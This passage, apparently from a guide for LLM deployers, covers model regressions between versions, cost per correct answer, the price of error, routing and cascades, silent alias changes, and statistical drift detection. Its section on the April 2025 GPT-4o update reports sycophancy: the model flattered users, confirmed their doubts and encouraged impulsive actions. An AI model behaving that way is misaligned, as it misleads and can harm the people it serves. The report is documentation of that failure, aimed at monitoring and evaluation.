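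Only the part of that range within a deployer's budget for one query is useful to it. The study allowed up to 10 million tokens for each attempt at a HealthBench conversation, compared with a usual limit of about 16,000. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, 10 million tokens would cost between $20 and $100, so an improvement that appears only at that budget is irrelevant to a deployer that spends one cent per answer.

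### Where the newer model did worse

The clearest decline appears in an engineering study. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to find faults, such as ambiguity and incompleteness, in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. A requirement states what a system must do. Experts had already marked the faults, and each model reviewed the set 100 times.

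| Model | Median share of real faults found | Median share of sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% |

On the first set of requirements, GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than GPT-5 and raised slightly more false alarms, so greater caution alone does not explain the drop. On the second set, GPT-5 found 61% of the faults and GPT-5.5 found 53%. Claude improved on the first set, where Opus 4.1 found 3% of the faults and Opus 4.7 found 33%.

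A hundred runs greatly reduce the noise in each model's answers, but they don't make 13 requirements representative of engineering. The settings may also have contributed to the decline, because Shefa and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.7 wherever a model allowed it. If the later GPT-5 models accepted that setting only with reasoning switched off, as GPT-6 did, they may have run without the reasoning that GPT-5 used.

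Other declines are smaller. On the science and engineering tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 48.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 46.1%, both at high reasoning effort. On *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional tasks for AI agents, Claude Sonnet gained 11.5 points from version 4 to 4.5 and then lost half a point with 4.6. Half a point could easily be noise, but a deployer would still have had little reason to expect better work from 4.6. Over the same three generations, Claude Opus rose from 61.3% to 65.2% and then 71.5%, so progress in one line of a provider's models is a poor guide to progress in another.

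A newer model can also use more tokens and complete less work. In the first trial of the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests learning across long series of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 60% more tokens than Gemini 3.7 Flash but completed less of the work (21.2% versus 25.3%).

### Small models against larger predecessors

Small newer models have often matched or beaten larger older ones. Providers seldom publish model sizes, so "small" usually means lower in the provider's range. On *OccuBench*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.9%, above Opus 4's 61.3% and almost level with Opus 4.5.

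The most recent evidence is from engineering. *PLE* (2026) ran models on 85 tasks, three times each, in seven agent programs (software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The results below are from Claude Code.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% |

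Sonnet 5.5 beat the larger Opus 5 in all seven programs, though by only 0.3 points in one. Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all seven, usually by about two to one. Opus 5.5 graded many of the answers and may have favoured those that resembled its own, including Sonnet 5.5's.

Small models have also done well at writing from material supplied to them. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning*, models explained patients' risk factors using the output of a separate prediction program. On 360 cases, GPT-5 mini averaged 96.0 for quality, compared with 90.4 for GPT-4o. In Verint's customer-service test, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku matched the larger but older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both tasks, the model received the important facts with the question, so it did not have to recall them.

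A newer, larger model can also fail to beat an older, smaller one. Claude Fable 5 is much larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it scored 88.0% on Patel and colleagues' business questions, while Sonnet scored 88.4%. With complete answers, Fable 5 scored 50.9% and Sonnet 49.6%. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic focused on programming and cybersecurity when it developed Fable 5, and that this did little for business analysis.

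## When is a cheaper or smaller model worth it?

When two models do about equally well, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the business questions, the one with the lower listed price can still cost the deployer more. Prices are listed per million tokens, so the cost of a complete answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses to produce it.

### From list price to the cost of a query

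Model A's cost of one cent per query is its input and output token counts multiplied by their prices. The price list includes those prices, but the number of tokens, including hidden reasoning tokens, and the number of calls per query depend on the model and the task.

The same prompt can use more input tokens on one model than on another. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which can differ between model families. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, identical instruction-following prompts averaged 375 input tokens on GPT-5.5 and 394 on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the customer paid for 5% more input on Sol. The mathematics prompts had the same count on both models, so the tokenizer may not be the cause of that increase.

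Caching lowers the bill because providers usually charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent request, such as the system prompt. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens in model A's one-cent query are system prompt, and the provider discounts them by 90%. The query then costs 0.64 cents. Many providers also give a discount for batches of work that can wait.

If a candidate model returns unreadable output on 5% of queries and the software retries each one, the bill rises by about 5%. Agents cost even more, because they complete a task over many calls, and each call usually includes the record of all the earlier steps.

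### Cheaper per token, more expensive per answer

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices and actual costs of every pair of eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. An earlier version of the paper, with nine sets of tasks, found such reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (22%).

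GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a mathematics problem from the earlier version, in visible answers of similar length. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash cost $3.

| Model | Hidden reasoning tokens | Visible tokens | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 3.7 cents |

Over all nine sets, GPT-5.2 cost $527 and Gemini 3 Flash cost $643. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without the hidden reasoning, the average number of reversals per set fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs.

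The paper's most extreme case is less useful to a deployer because Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with extended reasoning switched off. In that case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro, despite having a lower list price. The paper also analyses cost separately from accuracy, so a model that cost more may also have given better answers. Reversals were rarest (11%) on open-ended chat requests, which are closer to the work of many assistants than competition mathematics is.

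When the gap in list price is very large, the cheaper model is also unlikely to end up costing more because it generates more tokens. At the prices given earlier, GPT-6 Luna would have to generate about 19,400 output tokens for its answer to cost as much as a 400-token answer from GPT-6 Sol.

The cost of the same query also varies between runs. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 mathematics problems to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in one case it used 9.7 times as many. A few trial questions are therefore a poor basis for a budget. The deployer can also measure cost on the frozen test set used for accuracy.

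### Token use after an upgrade

Two versions from the same provider can use very different numbers of tokens at the same effort setting. On the hard mathematics problems in Xu and Wu's study, the average request took 8,098 tokens with GPT-5.4 and 4,150 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also 7.3 points more accurate. Even if GPT-5.5 had cost twice as much per output token, the output bill would have been about the same.

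The next upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, instead raised average token use on instruction following by 36%, from 1,357 to 1,847 tokens per request, while the strict score fell. Median use grew by only 13%, because most of the increase came from long requests. The 95th percentile rose from 3,339 tokens to 5,613. A deployer who checked a few typical queries would have missed most of the extra cost.

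### Paying for more reasoning

When reasoning models first appeared, providers charged far more per token for them than for ordinary models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the premium fell from 83 times an ordinary model's price to about 0.5 times within two quarters, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Reasoning models now cost more mainly because they use more tokens.

Those tokens help more with some tasks than others. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares gains in accuracy against the number of extra tokens generated, across 151 runs on seven benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on tasks such as competition mathematics and programming, where each step depends on the previous one. It added little on MMLU-Pro, because thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing fact. Returns also diminished quickly. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort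 raised its score by 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most questions to the medicines assistant have answers in a leaflet, so they would probably gain little from long reasoning, although a dose calculation might benefit.

A deployer needs many runs to measure the cost of an effort setting. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent.

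| Request | Correct | Mean cost | Median cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 4.2 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Effort left out | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 4.1 cents | 7.7 cents |

The explicit request cost 1.0 cents more on average (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0). Moon detected no difference in accuracy, but the interval allows for a gain of up to 4.7 points. The explicit request went first in each pair, so changes in the service over the session may have contributed to the cost gap. The median costs were nearly equal, which suggests that a few expensive calls account for most of the gap. On one problem, the same request cost anywhere from 0.06 cents to 39 cents, and the cheap runs gave wrong answers.

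In the experiment, average cost differed by 15% between two settings that the provider describes as identical, so a gap of that size between two candidates needs confirmation. The result doesn't show that typing "high" makes Claude more expensive.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting on eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. To separate waste from useful work, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. With GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of programming tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The increase came partly from longer reasoning and partly from more calls, which rose from 14.7 to 28.4 per task.

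Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every effort setting, it averaged 21.5 calls at "none", compared with 5.4 at low, and cost 4.6 times as much. An assistant that makes only one call per question would not have this problem.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. This policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark. The median saving was 25% on competition mathematics and 42% on science questions, including the cost of the second attempts. The comparison somewhat overstates the policy's advantage, because the policy gives the model two chances at a hard task and the fixed setting gives it only one. Sun and colleagues also used the benchmark's answer key as the check. A programming assistant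 can run tests on its code, but the medicines assistant has no such check for a new question.

### Cost per correct answer

A common way to compare models is to plot accuracy against cost. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. All three models in the medicines example are on it, because each more accurate model also costs more. The frontier is useful for ruling out clearly bad choices, but not for ranking the models that remain.

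Dividing cost by accuracy does produce a ranking. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer to a problem as

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt is correct

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each correct answer costs twice as much as an attempt. Applying the formula to the averages in the example gives

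- A: 1.0 / 0.86 = 1.16 cents
- B: 1.4 / 0.88 = 1.59 cents
- C: 0.2 / 0.84 = 0.24 cents

C wins easily, but the formula leaves out what happens when someone acts on a wrong answer, so C would win by the same amount if the assistant recommended films instead of medicines. In effect, an error counts as costing only as much as another attempt, which for C is about a quarter of a cent.

That makes sense only if somebody notices the error and another attempt can fix it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and gave each model 20 attempts at each task. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts, but it failed all 20 attempts on about 11% of the tasks. That would almost never happen if every attempt at every task had a 51.7% chance of success. Across the models, many failed attempts changed records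 and then ended normally, so nothing would have triggered a retry, and the customer's booking might already have been wrong.

Erol and colleagues partly allow for this by calculating the cost separately for each problem. If a model never solves a problem, its cost per correct answer is infinite, so they use the cost of a human expert instead. With the expert included, an olympiad-qualifying mathematics problem cost an average of $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and $14.01 with GPT-4o. Small models were cheapest for simple arithmetic, and large ones did best on questions that needed broad knowledge. These models are now old, but the method still shows how an expensive model can save money when a person handles its failures.

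### The price of error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put the cost of mistakes directly into the comparison. The price of error is what the deployer would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The full cost of a query is then

full cost = cost of the answer + price of error × error rate

Similar terms account for waiting time and refusals to answer. In the medicines example, A is wrong on 14% of queries, B on 12% and C on 16%.

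| Price of error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1.7 cents | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cents |
| $0.30 | 5.2 cents | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| $5.00 | 71.0 cents | 61.4 cents | 80.2 cents |

B costs 1.2 cents more per query than C and makes four fewer errors per hundred queries, so their total costs are equal when an error costs $0.012 / 0.04 = $0.30. C is the best choice if errors cost less than that, and B is if they cost more. A is never the best choice, even though neither of the others beats it on both cost and accuracy, because sending half the queries to B and half to C at random would match its 86% accuracy for 0.8 cents a query instead of 1.0.

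The $0.30 threshold depends on accuracy figures from only 500 queries. Suppose B alone was right on 45 of them and C alone on 25. B's lead is then 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. Dividing the extra cost by each end of that interval gives a range for the threshold.

| Choice | Extra cost per query | Extra accuracy (95% interval) | Price of error at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
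| B instead of C | 1.2 cents | 4.0 points (0.7 to 7.3) | $0.30 ($0.17 to $1.62) |
| B instead of A | 0.4 cents | 2.0 points (−1.0 to 5.0) | $0.20 ($0.08 to never) |
| A instead of C | 0.8 cents | 2.0 points (−0.8 to 4.8) | $0.40 ($0.17 to never) |

"Never" appears because the data are consistent with no gain in accuracy, and without a gain, paying more isn't worthwhile whatever an error costs. A deployer who puts the cost of an error at ten cents or at ten dollars can choose between B and C without a larger test, but one who puts it at 50 cents can't be sure which is the better choice.

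Waiting time can also move the threshold. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, or 0.9 cents a second. If B took one second longer than C and the user did nothing else while waiting, B's extra cost would rise from 1.2 to about 2.1 cents, and the threshold would rise from $0.30 to $0.53.

The same arithmetic works for reasoning effort. According to DeepSeek figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), raising the V4.1-Flash model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If the output of a low-effort answer costs 0.1 cents, the higher setting adds 0.15 cents per answer and prevents 9.2 errors per hundred answers, so it is worth using once an error costs more than about 1.6 cents.

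### Estimating the price of error

Few organisations know what a wrong answer costs them. Zellinger and Thomson illustrate one way to estimate it, using medical diagnosis and American malpractice lawsuits. They assume that

- the average lawsuit costs $500,000;
- doctors face one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses;
- two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error;
- one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

In the paper's calculation, 100,000 diagnoses would include 1,000 errors, which would lead to two thirds of a lawsuit on average. At $500,000 per lawsuit, each error costs $500,000 × (2/3) / 1,000 = $333, although the paper first gives an estimate of "about $1,000".

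Neither figure is precise. The share of wrong diagnoses is a rough guess, and if it were one in 20, the result would be $67. The calculation also leaves out patients who are harmed but never sue. This is a flaw in both the data and the definition, because an organisation's willingness to pay may not cover harm to other people.

Even so, a rough estimate is often enough. If each error costs $333, B's extra 0.4 cents per query over A would be worth paying if it prevented one error in 83,000 queries. Most wrong answers from a medicines assistant would do less damage than a wrong diagnosis. But if one in a thousand led to $5,000 of harm and the rest did none, the average error would cost $5, still far above the range in which C could be the best choice.

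### The cost of switching

The deployer already runs A, and the calculation so far leaves out the cost of switching to another model. Suppose that validating a replacement costs $20,000, including pharmacists' time and any software changes.

C saves $800 a month on the provider's bill, so repaying the $20,000 would take 25 months, even if its extra errors cost nothing. Some models are withdrawn sooner than that. Anthropic dropped the May 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 from its API after about 13 months.

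B adds $400 a month to the bill but makes 2,000 fewer errors a month. At $5 each, those errors would have cost $10,000, so the net benefit is $9,600 a month and B recovers the cost of validation in about two months. Across the accuracy interval from the paired test, B could recover that cost in less than a month or never recover it.

The switching cost can also make keeping A the best choice. In its first year, B would cost $24,800 more than A ($20,000 for validation and $4,800 in higher bills) and prevent 24,000 errors. If the deployer counts only that year, B is worth it when an error costs more than $1.03. Below that, the deployer should keep A, because switching to C wouldn't recover the cost of validating it within the year, however much an error costs.

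Waiting for A's price to fall probably won't help much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index built from 21,024 posted prices and the models' benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), but the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the saving went to customers who moved to newer models. For example, a table in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that OpenAI's old o1 model still cost $60 per million output tokens on 24 September 2026, six times the price of GPT-6 Sol.

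The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, before the GPT-6 models came out. The data don't show whether the price of a completed task fell, because newer models may use more tokens and the token counts were measured only once, in mid-2026. In a study Zhu cites, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. List prices also leave out caching and negotiated discounts.

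### Should a deployer buy the strongest model?

Zellinger and Thomson recommend using the most powerful model available when automating "meaningful human tasks", since a few cents per query is trivial compared with the cost of human errors or wages. On difficult mathematics questions, the reasoning models they tested became the better choice once an error cost more than a very small amount. They give this threshold as $0.01 in the abstract and $0.20 in the results, both less than a few minutes' pay. When they also valued waiting time at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10.

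For the medicines assistant, this is good advice as long as "most powerful" means most accurate on the deployer's own queries. It is poor advice for high-volume, low-stakes work. Suppose another organisation uses the same three models, with the same accuracy, to label ten million emails a month, and each wrong label costs five cents, the price of about five seconds of a clerk's time.

| Model | Provider's bill | Cost of errors | Total per month |
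|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $70,000 | $170,000 |
| B | $140,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| C | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The total cost with the most accurate model would be twice that with C. Moving from A to C would save $70,000 a month and recover the cost of a $20,000 validation in about nine days. Zellinger and Thomson exclude work of this kind, such as running a model over a large database, so the example limits where their advice applies but doesn't contradict their results.

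Volume also determines whether it is worth running an open-weight model on the deployer's own hardware. Wani and colleagues put the five-year cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at $1.013 million, or about $17,000 a month, whether it is busy or idle. A small model would need less hardware, but an organisation paying $1,000 a month for its assistant would still have little to gain from switching, while one paying $100,000 a month might save money.

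### Using more than one model

A router chooses which model will handle a question before either one answers. Sending some topics to one model and the rest to another can save money as well as avoid negative flips. For the medicines assistant, the router could send the 1% of questions about overdoses to B and the rest to C, for an average of 0.21 cents a query. This suits an assistant whose errors are serious on a few recognisable topics and minor elsewhere. The router's mistakes matter a great deal, because an overdose question that it fails to recognise goes to the weaker model.

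A cascade sends each query to the small model first, then passes it to the large one if the small model's answer seems uncertain. Suppose C answers all 500 test queries and passes 100 of them to B. The average cost per query is 0.2 cents plus a fifth of 1.4 cents, or 0.48 cents. If those 100 were a random sample, the cascade would get about 424 right, slightly more than C's 420. If they instead included 30 of the 45 queries that only B gets right, and only five of the 25 that only C gets right, the cascade would get 445 right, more than B alone, for about a third of B's price.

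The value of a cascade depends on how well its first model recognises its own errors. Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades that passed difficult mathematics questions to Qwen3 235B. Leaving waiting time aside, Qwen3 235B alone generally did better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was poor at answering the questions but good at judging its answers. This cascade beat Qwen3 235B alone in most scenarios, with errors costing up to $10,000. The test had only 250 questions, and Llama 3.1 405B also marked the answers, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was.

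Cascades and routers also add work. A query that goes to both models takes longer, and the second model can't use the first one's cached input. The deployer has to validate both models and the rule that chooses between them, and repeat the tests when any of the three changes. At 100,000 queries a month, replacing B with the cascade above would save $920 a month on the provider's bill. It would take almost 22 months to recoup another $20,000 of validation.

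## Can a model change while its name stays the same?

The comparisons so far assume that model A stays the same while the deployer decides whether to replace it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which spread widely online, made many people doubt that. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

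In one task, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, reasoning step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, in replies that averaged 821 characters, but the June version usually just answered "No".

All 500 numbers in that test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version usually did the arithmetic. In one reply, the March version listed the possible factors of 19,997 and declared the number prime without trying any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in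 response to a particular prompt). They concluded that the behaviour had changed and that the test gave no evidence of lost capability.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites to the 500 primes in the test. GPT-4's accuracy on this mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that labels every number composite would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result fits less well, because if that version still scored 97.6% on the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right (2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4). Narayanan and Kapoor's composites may have been harder, because they left out numbers with a factor below 30, including all the even ones.

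Either kind of change can break an assistant, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In the programming task, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting quotation marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. For the revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text and tested the code again, and more of the June version's answers passed. A deployer could handle the quotation marks with a better parser, but only after noticing them.

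The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so it doesn't prove that models change silently, although people often take it as proof. A deployer that requested the March snapshot by its full name could keep using it until OpenAI retired it. To show that a model changed under one name, a study has to test the same name at two times.

### When the provider moves an alias

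A provider can change a model without changing its name, most simply by pointing an alias at a new model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records 11 such changes to the alias deepseek-chat in less than two years.

| Date of move | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next move |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
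| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 91, to the planned end of the name |

DeepSeek announced every move, so none was a silent update. A deployer who didn't read the log would still have experienced version drift. V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week, less time than Tursio needed to migrate its prompts even after it had a routine for it.

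Most of these changes improved scores. In March 2025, for example, DeepSeek reported a rise from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The update also changed the model's style in Chinese, so a deployer who had tuned a prompt to the old style would have had to retest the prompt.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026 and retired it on 10 September. According to DeepSeek's *Your First API Call*, the name still works, but requests now go to the newer V4.1-Flash. A request to a retired model fails on Anthropic's API, so the deployer soon finds out, whereas on DeepSeek's the assistant keeps running on a model the deployer may never have tested.

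The log is worth reading, but it can contain mistakes. The entry for R1's release includes an instruction to call V3 by the name deepseek-reasoner, where "V3" should presumably be "R1".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat products can change even more often than API aliases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

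OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o every day could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again within a week, under one name. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

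OpenAI initially said that several changes had each looked useful but did harm in combination. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Deployers should be wary of relying on satisfaction ratings, because a change like this one could raise them.

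OpenAI also admits that it did not proactively announce the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future. The episode is most relevant to organisations whose staff use ChatGPT and to deployers who call an alias that is updated along with it, such as chat-latest.

### Faults in serving

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident report, describes two faults:

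- From 5 August to 4 September, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, with a greater effect from 29 August.
- From 26 August to 5 September, another bug affected some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic later found that it had affected Opus 3 too.

Anthropic's later technical account describes three faults in its serving infrastructure. In the worst hour, the company sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The incident affected the API as well as the chat product. Requesting a specific snapshot would not have protected a deployer, because the faults were in the systems that run the weights.

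A fault that affects few requests is very hard to see from outside. Suppose an assistant normally gets 86% of its answers right but only 60% when a request hits the fault. If 1% of requests are affected, overall accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, far too little for a 500-query test to detect. If 16% are affected, it falls by about four points.

Anthropic says it never intentionally lowers quality, whether because of demand or for any other reason. Outsiders can't verify that, but the bugs are enough to explain the complaints.

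Even the provider can be slow to find the cause. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug that discarded earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions.

### Choosing probes and recording a baseline

A deployer can watch for changes by sending a fixed set of queries, called probes, at regular intervals. Rerunning the full test set would also work, but marking 500 answers every week is expensive. Probes don't need marking at first, because the deployer compares the new answers with earlier ones instead of with an answer key.

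For the medicines assistant, 25 probes might include ordinary questions, overdose questions, requests the model should refuse, and tasks with a strict output format. The prime-number study shows why yes-or-no probes need some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no". If the correct answer is always "yes", a growing tendency to say "no" looks like a collapse in ability.

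The deployer should send the probes straight to the model's API, with the same prompt, settings and retrieved passages each time. If those answers change, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If only the complete assistant's answers change, the deployer should first look at its own search, filters and code.

To measure ordinary run-to-run variation, the deployer can send each probe ten times, spread over several days and times of day. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ, so requests sent within a few minutes may not show the full variation. Comparing one half of these baseline responses with the other provides a null test, which should find no difference.

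*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Random variation therefore can't explain the largest changes they found.

The deployer must save the full text of the baseline answers, because it may be impossible to collect them again once the provider has changed the model.

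### Testing whether the answers have changed

A model's answers can change in ways that aren't obvious to a reader. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting such changes as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same probability distribution. One set can be the baseline and the other a new set of answers to the same probes.

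Their preferred test compares answers position by position and counts how many tokens match. It then calculates

distance = similarity within the baseline + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two baseline answers to the same probe match at 40% of positions on average, and so do two new answers, but a baseline answer and a new one match at only 28%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. If nothing had changed, all three similarities would be about 40% and the distance would be close to zero. This distance is a version of a standard statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy.

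To check whether a distance of 0.24 is larger than chance would produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers to each probe, as Xu and Wu did, and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.24, the test reports a change at the 1% level.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open-weight models they had deliberately altered, for example by reducing the numerical precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed almost a quarter of the changes. It was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16.

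The test could also detect extra training on an unrelated subject. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a small set of programming examples, the test detected a change in the model's Wikipedia continuations more than half the time, even after one pass through the examples. A deployer's probes may therefore reveal an update that the provider intended for a different kind of work.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services that offered Llama models through nine companies. They ran each test ten times, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flagged a service as different if at least half of the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon Bedrock. All of Together AI's services passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication.

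Testing is cheap. On the most expensive service, one audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. For the medicines assistant, sending 25 probes ten times each would cost about $2.50 at model A's price, or about $130 a year if the deployer did it weekly.

Weekly testing will also produce false alarms. At the 5% level, a deployer should expect 2.6 a year from a model that never changes. The 1% level reduces this to about one every two years, but the test will miss more small changes. Repeating the probes after an alarm costs little and shows whether the difference persists.

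*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. Its tests found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because different serving software can produce different text. When smaller models were compressed to lower precision, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5%, which is how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would report a change if there was none.

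The first criticism is very serious for someone trying to prove that a host swapped the model. It matters less to a deployer, who would also want to know about a change in serving software. But a change in outputs alone isn't enough for the deployer to claim that the weights have changed.

An alarm does not show that the answers are worse. In Gao and colleagues' programming task, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. So after a confirmed alarm, the deployer should rerun the marked test set and compare the scores with the incumbent's earlier ones.

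For an agent, a change in its choice of tools can matter more than a change in wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to those choices, so the wording of the agent's replies doesn't affect the result. Suppose a medicines agent used to search the leaflets in 80% of runs of a probe and ask the user a question in 20%, and the split is now 60% to 40%. The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which the deployer can again compare with the distances that chance would produce.

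### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, usually as logarithms. These log probabilities can reveal small changes much faster than the text can. For example, if the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" falls from 70% to 65%, the log probabilities show both figures directly. With text alone, the deployer would need about 1,400 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level.

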